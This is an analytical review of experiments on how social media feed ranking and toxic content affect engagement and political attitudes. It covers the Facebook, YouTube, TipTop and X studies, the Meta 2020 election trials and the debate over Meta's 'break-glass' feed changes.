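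*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a desktop browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without notice. It hid any post, comment or reply that a classifier estimated more than 30% of readers would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%, or 0.9 standard deviations.

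People then used the platforms less. An index combining time, clicks, reactions, posts and advert views fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, where the effects were strongest, users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) and saw 27% fewer adverts. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media. A platform that removed toxic posts when its competitors didn't could therefore lose some attention to them.

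Hiding any 7% of posts might make a feed duller, and the researchers did not test this directly by hiding a random 7% from a comparison group. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, they showed some participants more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to click through to the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. This makes it more likely that toxicity was also the cause in the field experiment.

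The survey also offers some evidence on whether people enjoyed what they clicked on. Participants said how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a comparable neutral one, while profanity without hate made no difference. They rated the profane post as more entertaining than its clean counterpart and the hateful post as less entertaining than its neutral one, but training a ranking model on clicks would reward showing either.

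The large cut in toxicity still had only a small effect on overall engagement. Hostility gives a post an advantage over others in the feed, but people come to these platforms mostly for other reasons.

### Replaying a viewer's history on YouTube

If hostile or partisan posts win attention, users who see many of them may be following the recommendations or looking for the material themselves. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) designed a method for YouTube, called counterfactual bots, to separate the two:

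1. The researchers take the viewing history of a real person.
2. Several automated accounts watch the same videos in the same order, so that YouTube has the same information about each of them.
3. From a chosen point, one account continues to copy what the person actually watched. The others stop copying and pick only from YouTube's recommendations, according to a fixed rule.
4. The researchers compare how partisan the videos are from that point on.

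Suppose 40 of a viewer's next hundred videos come from highly partisan channels, while an account that follows only recommendations watches 25 such videos of its next hundred. The viewer must have added partisan videos to those recommended, perhaps through searches, subscriptions or links from other sites. If the recommendation-only account had watched 60, the recommendations would have been steering the viewer towards partisan videos, and the viewer would have been avoiding some of them.

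Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that, on average, the accounts that relied only on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did, and the gap was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. Duskin and colleagues place this result among several studies that find that users' preferences are the main influence on what they see.

The method improves on ordinary audits because the bots' histories come from real people instead of a researcher's idea of a partisan. But it compares a person with a recommender system that already has that person's history, which earlier recommendations may have helped create. The method also can't show what people would watch on a version of YouTube with no personal recommendations, because testing that would require changing the platform.

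### Two million people with random posts

For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) persuaded an Indian video and image app with about 200 million users, which Kalra calls TipTop, to make such a change. The app's recommender system is designed to maximise the time people spend on it, and few users rely on following friends. From February 2023 until the end of the year, 2 million randomly chosen users received random posts, while another 6 million kept the usual ranking. None of them knew about the experiment, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour to please a researcher.

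The platform normally represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers, as in the matching method described by De Pasquale and colleagues. To create the random feed, it gave treated users random lists close to the average user's, so they saw roughly what an average person would see rather than a uniform draw from everything on the app. The experiment therefore measures the effect of personalisation, but not the effect of any tendency the system has to favour posts that appeal to everyone.

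Kalra analysed 231,814 active Hindi-speaking users and used Google's Perspective software to label posts as toxic. Most of the toxic political posts attacked Muslims. In the first month, treated users viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the app. These are averages, and the effects varied widely with how toxic users' feeds were before the experiment.

| First month | Average user | Fifth with the least toxic feeds before | Fifth with the most toxic feeds before |
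|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed under usual ranking | 19 | 10 | 38 |
| Change in toxic posts viewed | −27% | 3 more posts | −49% |
| Change in all posts viewed | −14% | no fall | −23% |
| Change in toxic posts shared | −20% | no rise | −34% |

Personalisation had been reducing some users' exposure to toxic posts and increasing others'. A regulator who switched it off would reverse both effects.

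Exposure to toxic posts fell partly because people used the platform less. If the average user views 14% fewer posts and 27% fewer toxic ones, the toxic proportion of their feed has fallen by about 15%. Roughly half of the reduction in exposure therefore came from this lower proportion and half from less use. Kalra's more recent summary, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), repeats the 27% figure and attributes it mainly to reduced use by people with a strong interest in toxic material. In the survey, those users reported spending more time on other apps, so some of their exposure may have moved there.

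Treated users' sharing of toxic posts fell by less than their viewing of them. When they saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it than users with the usual ranking were. Kalra interprets this as people seeking out what they like when the feed no longer supplies it. The treated users did search more, but searches led to only 0.01% of the posts they viewed and 0.004% of those they shared, so searching can explain very little of the increase in their sharing rate.

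A simpler explanation is that people want to share only a limited number of posts. Many TipTop users look for posts to forward on WhatsApp. Someone who forwards two insulting posts a month to the same group of friends may do so whether the feed contains 40 to choose from or 20. With 20, their forwarding rate per post seen would be twice as high, with no extra effort or change in taste. Similarly, when Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook in 2020, participants engaged with those sources less in total but more often per post they saw (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

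Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 of the users and found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. The survey could rule out effects of 5 percentage points or more. On a question that divides people evenly, 5 points is 0.1 standard deviations, so the survey would have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found. Only about 40% of people answered the telephone waves, and fewer answered the first wave, which was sent on WhatsApp.

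### What the elasticity of 0.16 means

Kalra's March 2025 paper reports that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts lowers toxic sharing by only 0.16%. This number comes from a model of user behaviour and not directly from the experiment. The raw figures would give a much higher one: a 20% fall in sharing divided by a 27% fall in viewing is about 0.74. But the raw figures include people who shared fewer toxic posts because they were using the app less. The model looks at the mix of posts instead:

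toxic proportion of shares = (toxic proportion of feed)^θ × (user's own taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)

The number θ measures how much the feed influences what people share. It would be 0 if the feed had no influence and 1 if people shared in proportion to what they saw. Kalra estimates it at 0.16.

If a user's taste and feed are both 10% toxic, 10% of what they share is toxic too. If the platform then halves the toxic proportion of their feed to 5%, the toxic proportion of their shares falls only to 0.05^0.16 × 0.10^0.84, or about 9%.

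The estimate depends on how the model measures taste, which nobody can observe directly. Kalra assumes that the platform had already matched each feed to its user before the experiment, so someone whose feed was 10% toxic had a 10% taste for toxic posts. The model also treats tastes as fixed. If months of recommendations had led people to enjoy toxic posts, the model would count that as a taste they had brought to the platform. The elasticity of 0.16 therefore describes how established users respond to a new feed, but doesn't show where their tastes came from.

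The equation also fits one result poorly. It predicts that people with a less toxic feed will share a slightly less toxic mix. But in the first month, while the toxic proportion of treated users' feeds fell by 0.64 percentage points on average, the toxic proportion of their shares rose by a tiny 0.12 points from about 7%.

### Amplification and demand together

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure what people want differently. Kalra counts a share as a preference, while Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, a share may come from the impulsive self, and a survey answer is closer to the reflective one. Users can eagerly share hostile posts and still wish they saw fewer of them, so evidence that people seek out such material is weak evidence that they are content with it. The 35%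 fall in time spent on TipTop shows that people value a personalised feed, but most of what they lost was harmless material such as greetings and devotional posts.

Ranking can also increase people's exposure to toxic posts by keeping them on the platform longer, even if it reduces the share of posts that are toxic. In a randomised comparison on Twitter cited by Duskin and colleagues, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) found that the algorithmic feed had a lower rate of abusive posts than the chronological one, but people using it still saw more toxic material in total. For example, if ranking cuts the abusive share from 5% to 4% but raises the number of posts read from 100 to 150, a user sees six abusive posts instead of five. The lower rate of abuse doesn't contradict the audit by Milli and colleagues, because an angry attack on the other party need not be abusive.

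People's behaviour may also be more flexible than Kalra's elasticity suggests. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cut the toxicity of what people saw by 73%, the posts and comments those people wrote became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter within six weeks. That is a fall of 0.3% to 0.4% for each 1% cut in exposure, at least twice Kalra's figure. The comparison is rough, because writing posts is different from sharing them, and people who never see an insult can't reply to it with another.

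Established users' existing follows and habits seem to explain more of the partisan slant of their feeds than ranking does. Ranking adds anger and hostility, particularly in political posts. It is unknown how far ranking also shaped those follows and habits. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so even a chronological feed partly reflects earlier ranking. Kalra left out everyone who joined TipTop after the experiment began, so that study doesn't show how ranking affects users from the day they join. A trial that assigned people to ranked or random feeds from their first day on a platform, and tracked whom they came to follow and what they came to share, would better test whether ranking creates users' demand for the content it shows them.

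## Did switching off ranking on Facebook and Instagram change political beliefs?

Kalra's survey in India found no political effect from replacing personalised posts with random ones, but it could have missed a change of several percentage points. Far more precise tests took place in the United States, where Meta let outside academics alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the presidential election of November 2020. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject them only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous. He also said that the researchers were less independent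 than they could have been because Meta had set the agenda, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

### Three changes to the feed

Three trials ran at the same time, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In the first, Guess and colleagues gave some participants a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram. In the second, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess's team removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. In the third, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan's team ranked posts from friends, groups and pages on a user's own political side lower, so that the user saw fewer of them. This applied to all posts from those sources, including ones unrelated to politics. Facebook's software estimated each user's political leaning from their activity, and the leaning of groups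 and pages from their audiences.

| | Chronological feed | No reshared posts | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | About 23,000 on Facebook | 23,377 on Facebook |
| Like-minded share of Facebook feed (control group: 53.7%) | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Opposing share of Facebook feed (control group: 20.7%) | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
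| Untrustworthy content on Facebook | Up by more than two-thirds | Down | Down by about a quarter |
| Time on Facebook | Much less | About 5% less | No significant change |
| Affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Knowledge and factual beliefs | No significant change | News knowledge down 0.07 s.d. | No significant change in belief in false claims |

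The three trials have the same control-group figures for like-minded and opposing sources, which suggests that they shared one control group. If so, their results are not fully independent, because anything unusual about that group would affect all three.

The chronological feed almost halved the uncivil content people saw on Facebook, but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources. People also spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer's figure of 73% for this drop seems to be a misreading, because 73% is how much more time the control group spent on Facebook than the average American user. People who lost the ranked feed moved some of their time elsewhere, spending 2.19 more hours on TikTok and 5.63 more hours on YouTube over the whole study.

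Removing reshares had the clearest effect on what people knew. It reduced political news of every quality. Iyer reports that untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5% of the feed, though those figures fit political news better, since Cunningham (2023) puts political news at 6% of the control group's feed and untrustworthy content at 3%. More of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing all of it left people less informed on balance. The loss of 0.07 s.d. would move the middle person from the 50th to about the 47th percentile of news knowledge. This loss is clear for the people in the trial but less certain for Facebook users in general. A rule against viral posts would therefore have reduced news knowledge, and the trial found no reduction in polarisation to offset that.

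Nyhan and colleagues made the largest change to the mix of sources. On a typical day, the control group saw 143 posts from like-minded sources out of 267, and the treatment group saw 92 out of 255. The share of posts from sources with no clear leaning rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. The share from the other side rose less, because most people follow few opposing sources whose posts could move up. Uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed.

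### How small an effect could the trials have missed?

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said a "growing body of research" showed little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarisation. Some of the project's own researchers strongly disagreed with that reading, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Whether the results support Clegg depends on how large an effect they rule out, and Cunningham points out that none of the papers' abstracts gave that figure.

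Every estimated effect on affective polarisation was smaller than 0.03 s.d., with a 95% confidence interval extending about 0.03 s.d. either side. Cunningham summarises this as an effect of less than 0.03 s.d., which is slightly too strong, because an estimate of 0.02 with that margin still allows a true effect of 0.05. It is safer to conclude that the trials exclude effects larger than about 0.06 s.d., and exclude effects larger than 0.03 s.d. only where the estimate was close to zero.

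Nyhan and colleagues set a looser limit of 0.12 s.d. so that it would hold for all eight of their main attitude measures, which included ideological extremity, views on issues, and beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. The eighth, which measured how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, rose by 0.056 s.d., with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111. This increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If it was real, people who saw fewer like-minded posts became slightly more consistent partisans, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect. The researchers also checked 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with more extreme views or less digital experience, and none remained significant after correction.

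These limits are tight for a political experiment, but polarisation has grown slowly. Cunningham reports that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 s.d. over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 s.d. a year. The surveys measured attitudes after an average of about six weeks of treatment. An effect of 0.03 s.d. in that time would equal about a year of the national increase, and these trials could easily have missed it. Stray and colleagues later detected an effect of that size with re-ranked feeds. Cunningham concludes that the Meta trials were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to American polarisation, but he doubts, based on other evidence, that it was the main cause.

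The treatments also made fairly little difference to the political content people saw. Political content made up about 14% of the control group's Facebook feed and 5% of its Instagram feed. Participants in the like-minded trial saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 14% of those were political, they saw about seven fewer political posts a day, while their television, conversations and other apps stayed the same. It would be surprising if that had greatly changed anyone's political beliefs during a presidential campaign.

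All the participants were existing users who used Facebook more than most. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture the effects of earlier years on the platform. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them. The same caution applies to ranking as a whole, since Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching X's ranked feed on and off separately and found that the effects were not equal and opposite. Participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, so the experiments would largely miss any effect that spreads between people.

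### Paying people to leave altogether

A fourth experiment paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram entirely. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the relevant platform. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before election day. The rest received $25 to stay off for the first week only, so that both groups went through the same procedure. The comparison therefore covers the last five weeks, when about 15% of the treatment group and 90% of the control group used the platform on a given day.

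| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook (95% interval) | Effect of leaving Instagram (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.031 s.d. (−0.062 to −0.000) | −0.030 s.d. (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Polarisation on issues | Not significant; beyond ±0.04 s.d. excluded | Not significant; beyond ±0.04 s.d. excluded |
| Overall political knowledge | −0.033 s.d. (−0.069 to 0.003) | Not significant (−0.028 to 0.050) |
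| Political participation | −0.167 s.d. | −0.090 s.d. |
| Voter turnout | Not significant; beyond about 1.6 percentage points excluded | Not significant; beyond about 1.6 percentage points excluded |

Like the complier calculation above, these estimates describe people who stayed away because they were paid to. Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, both of which are harder to do without an account.

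The knowledge result for Facebook combines two opposite changes. People who left became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations. They may also have become better at rejecting false stories in circulation, by 0.042 standard deviations, although this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For example, fewer of them believed that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Both changes were small compared with the gap between graduates and non-graduates, which was more than half a standard deviation. The loss of news knowledge is consistent with the reshares trial, and *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election, corroborates it.

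Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Donald Trump. The researchers scored a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0, and the average fell by 0.026 (interval −0.046 to −0.005), equivalent to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden. The result just missed the threshold the team had set in advance, so the effect is not established, but it justifies another trial.

Allcott and colleagues treat the two polarisation results as null because neither was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. But the two experiments ran in parallel and produced almost identical estimates. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about −0.03 s.d., with an interval from roughly −0.05 to −0.01, which excludes zero. This is only suggestive, because nobody planned the test in advance and it assumes that the two platforms have the same effect,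 but it does make "no effect" a poor summary of the results.

Drop-out adds some uncertainty because about 91% of the Facebook treatment group finished the final survey, compared with 89% of the control group. In the worst case, calculated with Lee bounds, this gap could bias the result by about 0.05 s.d. in either direction, which is more than the estimate itself. Allcott and colleagues argue, based on several checks, that the real bias was probably much smaller.

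Like any deactivation experiment, this one measures the effect of losing a whole platform, not just its ranking. People who left Facebook also replaced part of it with other ranked feeds, spending about 8 more minutes a day on social apps other than Instagram. If leaving slightly reduces polarisation, the reason could be that people see less political talk of any kind, in which case changing the ranking might not have a similar effect.

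On hostility between parties, the 2020 results differ less from those of an earlier experiment than readers have often assumed. Allcott and other colleagues paid people to leave Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections, and reported that political polarisation fell by 0.16 s.d. Cunningham shows that much of this effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). For affective polarisation (hostility between parties) alone, the 2018 study found a non-significant fall of about 0.06 s.d., according to the 2024 paper.

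### Meta changed the feed during the trial

The control group in the chronological-feed trial was supposed to show what Facebook's ranking normally does. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged this in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter published that September in *Science*, which had also published the trial. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election, known as "break-glass" measures, and that the trial's paper had not reported them.

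Most of the list remains secret. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the measures, based on a leaked memo that Jackson co-wrote for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some measures pushed down posts in proportion to how likely Facebook's software rated them to be hate speech or incitement. Others pushed down posts with keywords about voter fraud, low-quality news publishers, and users who had repeatedly posted false stories. Meta withdrew the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and several others in December, then restored them after the attack. The control group's ranking therefore changed more than once within the three months.

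Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency measures using a separate Meta dataset of views of news links. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of that difference may have come from the emergency measures.

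In the trial, the chronological feed contained about 100 untrustworthy posts for every 59 in the ranked feed.

- If the measures cut the ranked feed's total by 24% throughout the trial, ordinary ranking would have shown about 78. The difference between the feeds would shrink from 41% to 22%.
- If the cut began on election day, it covered 51 of the trial's 91 days. Ordinary ranking would then have shown about 68, a difference of 32%.

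On either assumption, ordinary ranking still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The difference would have disappeared only if the measures had cut such content by 41% throughout the trial, or by about 73% from election day onwards.

The 24% figure is uncertain. It compares two periods, and an election changes which news people read even if the ranking stays the same. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source that had been reported for misinformation at least twice. A surge in false claims after the vote could also have hidden part of the measures' effect. Another paper from the Meta project, which Iyer summarises, found that views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, about when Meta was introducing the measures.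 For that narrow class of posts, the effect may have been far larger than 24% and begun earlier. The ranked feed's advantage is a sound finding about autumn 2020, but its size in normal times is unknown.

### The reply, and what the critique leaves standing

Guess and colleagues replied in an online letter that their results compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, that their paper had warned that another ranking might give different results, and that their overall conclusions stood. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge the warning, but it concerned a hypothetical alternative, so readers could not have learned from it that the ranking had changed during the trial.

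Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, published an editorial, "Context matters in social media", beside the letter. Thorp said no correction was warranted but that people citing the paper before the 2024 election needed to know about the concerns, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Guess (2024) corrected the original paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, in *Science* on 6 December.

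The critique is less of a problem for the results on attitudes. Random assignment still worked, so the difference between the groups fairly estimates the effect of replacing that autumn's ranked feed with a chronological one. But the critique limits how far that estimate applies to ordinary ranking. The chronological feed showed users less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and if both affect polarisation, the two changes may have partly cancelled out. Compared with an ordinary ranked feed, the chronological feed would have increased untrustworthy content by less and might have reduced polarisation a little.

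Any such effect was probably small. Untrustworthy content was about 3% of the control group's feed, and without a 24% cut it would have been about 4%. The reshares trial reduced untrustworthy content and the chronological-feed trial increased it, but neither detectably changed polarisation. The effect of the measures against incitement and hate speech is harder to judge, because nobody outside Meta knows how much of that material they removed. If it was the most polarising part of the feed, all three trials studied Facebook when its feed was less polarising than usual.

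The criticism applies less to the like-minded trial than to the chronological one. Both groups in the like-minded trial had ranked feeds, so measures applied to everyone would have affected both. Nyhan and colleagues also tracked exposure daily, and the gap between them in like-minded content held steady except during a server fault on 2 and 3 November. The deactivation experiment ended on 4 November, before most of the period that Bagchi and colleagues examined, so Meta's changes to the feed after the vote can't explain its small effects on polarisation.

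Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, even when researchers preregister every detail of a trial. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its ranking while it knows academics are watching and then change it back. They present no evidence that Meta did this in 2020, when it had an obvious reason to limit false claims about the election. But an ordinary product update during a trial would cause the same problem, and academics would need a dated log of ranking changes to notice it.

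A platform could also keep a third group on the ranking that was in use when the trial began. Comparing that group with the regular control group would measure the effect of any later changes. Twitter's long-running chronological group shows that companies can maintain such a comparison for years. But keeping such a group in November 2020 would have meant withholding protections from thousands of people when Meta had introduced them because it feared violence.

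## Did switching on X's algorithm change political beliefs?

The Meta trials removed all or part of a ranked feed from people who were used to it, and their political attitudes barely changed. Those trials could not show what happens when people start using a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both changes on X in the summer of 2023. Switching the algorithmic feed on moved opinions about current issues to the right, while switching it off had no detectable effect on them.

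### Two experiments in one

At the time, X offered a ranked "For You" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers could run the trial without the company's help. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 who completed a first survey, 4,965 completed a second one about seven weeks later. Their average age was 50, and 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans.

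At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and offered $2.50 for keeping to it and returning for the second survey. They estimated the effect of switching the algorithm on by comparing chronological users who moved to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed on the chronological one. They estimated the effect of switching it off in the same way, among people who started on the algorithmic feed.

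| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Switched on (580) | Stayed algorithmic (1,918) | Switched off (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

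### Opinions on issues moved, but party loyalties did not

Switching on the algorithm increased the weight people gave to Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. Each person's score moves in steps of a third, so the same change would result if one person in seven replaced another priority with a Republican one. People were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively.

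The researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index to guard against false positives. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to shift the middle person from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

A separate index of partisanship and affective polarisation changed by −0.004 s.d. after the algorithm was switched on and by 0.002 s.d. after it was switched off. The published p-values imply margins of error of about 0.04 s.d. or less, so the trial rules out a change in party feeling as large as the change on issues. It does not rule out a change of 0.03 s.d., the size that Stray and colleagues later detected.

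This pattern is common in research on older media. Judith Möller, a media researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, says that media typically affect which issues people consider important more easily than they affect people's values or party identification.

Among people who switched the algorithm off, the issue index moved only 0.017 s.d. in the conservative direction. The interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so seven weeks without the algorithm did not undo an effect as large as the 0.12 from switching it on. The two effects also differ statistically in size, which doesn't follow merely from one being significant and the other not. They would sum to zero if they were equal and opposite, but they sum to 0.14, with an interval of about 0.05 to 0.24.

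### What the algorithm promoted, and whom people followed

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. It collected posts from 784 participants at the start of the study and 599 at the end. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
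|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, although liberal posts remained about twice as common in both feeds. News organisations lost more than half their share. Möller considers this loss especially worrying because people saw less material that journalists had checked. The trial did not measure news knowledge, so it doesn't show whether people became less well informed.

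Gauthier and colleagues also obtained lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account (11.7% versus 8.0%). Their follows of conservative activists rose by 0.18 standard deviations, while their follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly.

The amount of exposure alone cannot explain this. Liberal activists' share of the feed rose slightly more than conservative activists' share, yet only conservative activists gained followers. Political content also changed more for Democrats than for Republicans and Independents. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and Independents, the shares were 52.4% and 54.2%. Yet Republicans and Independents seem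 to account for the shift in opinion, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people already inclined towards conservative messages were easier to persuade, but they warn that the sample is too small to test differences between subgroups reliably.

The algorithm's influence could last even in a chronological feed if it led people to follow new accounts. The researchers could check this because the extension saved the chronological feed even for people assigned to the algorithmic one. At the end of the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had stayed chronological (interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the trial. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. Gauthier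 and colleagues argue that the Meta trials found no political effects partly because the ranking had already influenced whom people followed, and switching it off left those follows in place.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for each step is thin. The result on follows of conservative accounts comes from 556 people who started on the chronological feed. Among the 270 of them who switched the algorithm on, a difference of 3.7 percentage points is about ten people. The comparison of chronological feeds probably includes even fewer people, since only about a quarter of participants started on that feed.

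The trial also never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, so it did not directly show whether a new opinion outlasts the feed that produced it. If the opinion does last, the accounts people followed while using the algorithmic feed may not be the cause. Someone who changed their mind about Ukraine in August might keep the new opinion without reading another post about it. Researchers could test persistence directly by adding a third group that used the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and then returned to the chronological one. To test whether the new follows explain it, they would also have to vary whether people could keep following those accounts.

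### How large is the effect likely to be?

The switching-on results come from only 1,206 people. The earlier rule that a trial can reliably detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors gives these limits:

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican priorities | 4.7 points | 0.7 to 8.7 | 5.7 points |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 5.5 points | 0.8 to 10.2 | 6.7 points |
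| Less positive view of Zelensky | 7.4 points | 1.8 to 13.0 | 8.0 points |
| Overall issue index | 0.12 s.d. | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.12 s.d. |

All three single-question estimates fall below their limits, and the index is almost exactly at its own. Significant results from a trial this small tend to be exaggerated. For the index, which has to move by at least 0.084 s.d. to pass the 5% test, the size of the exaggeration depends on the true effect:

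- If the true effect is 0.12 s.d., about 80% of such trials find a significant increase, and their estimates average 0.14.
- If it is 0.06, about 29% do, and their estimates average 0.11, nearly double the truth.
- If it is 0.03, about 10% do, and their estimates average 0.10, more than three times the truth.

The index result has a p-value of 0.004, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, and the true effect may well be below 0.12. The research team did not formally calculate the sample size it needed and chose the approximate number of participants based on its budget.

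The researchers asked about partisanship and feelings towards the parties in the first survey, but about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second. This also limited precision on the issues, because the researchers could adjust only the results on party feeling for each person's earlier answers. That is largely why the trial could detect much smaller changes in party feeling than in opinions on Ukraine.

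Reliably detecting an effect of 0.06 s.d. with the same design would take four times as many users starting on the chronological feed, about 4,800. Only a quarter of participants started on that feed, so the total sample would have to be nearly 20,000. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen of the Technical University of Dresden, quoted in Stieler's *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*, also says that measuring long-term and real-world effects would require much larger field experiments. He thinks these would need either cooperation from platforms, possibly required by law, or independent platforms built for research.

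### The people who had chosen the chronological feed

Users had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did differed from the rest. They were more likely to have a university degree (63% against 56%), to be white (82% against 77%) and to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). This doesn't bias the estimated effect of switching the algorithm on, because the researchers randomly split the chronological users into two groups. But the algorithm might affect the other three-quarters of users differently.

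It also offers another explanation for the difference between switching on and off, which is that people who choose a chronological feed may respond more to a change of feed than people who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's recorded characteristics, and the results held. They acknowledge that this cannot account for traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo makes the same point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), although she and the three other outside experts quoted there consider the experiment sound.

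The researchers describe the result as an effect of "initial exposure", but few participants can have been new to ranked feeds. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and some of the chronological users had probably tried it. If those users had already followed accounts the feed recommended, the trial would understate the effect on someone seeing a ranked feed for the first time.

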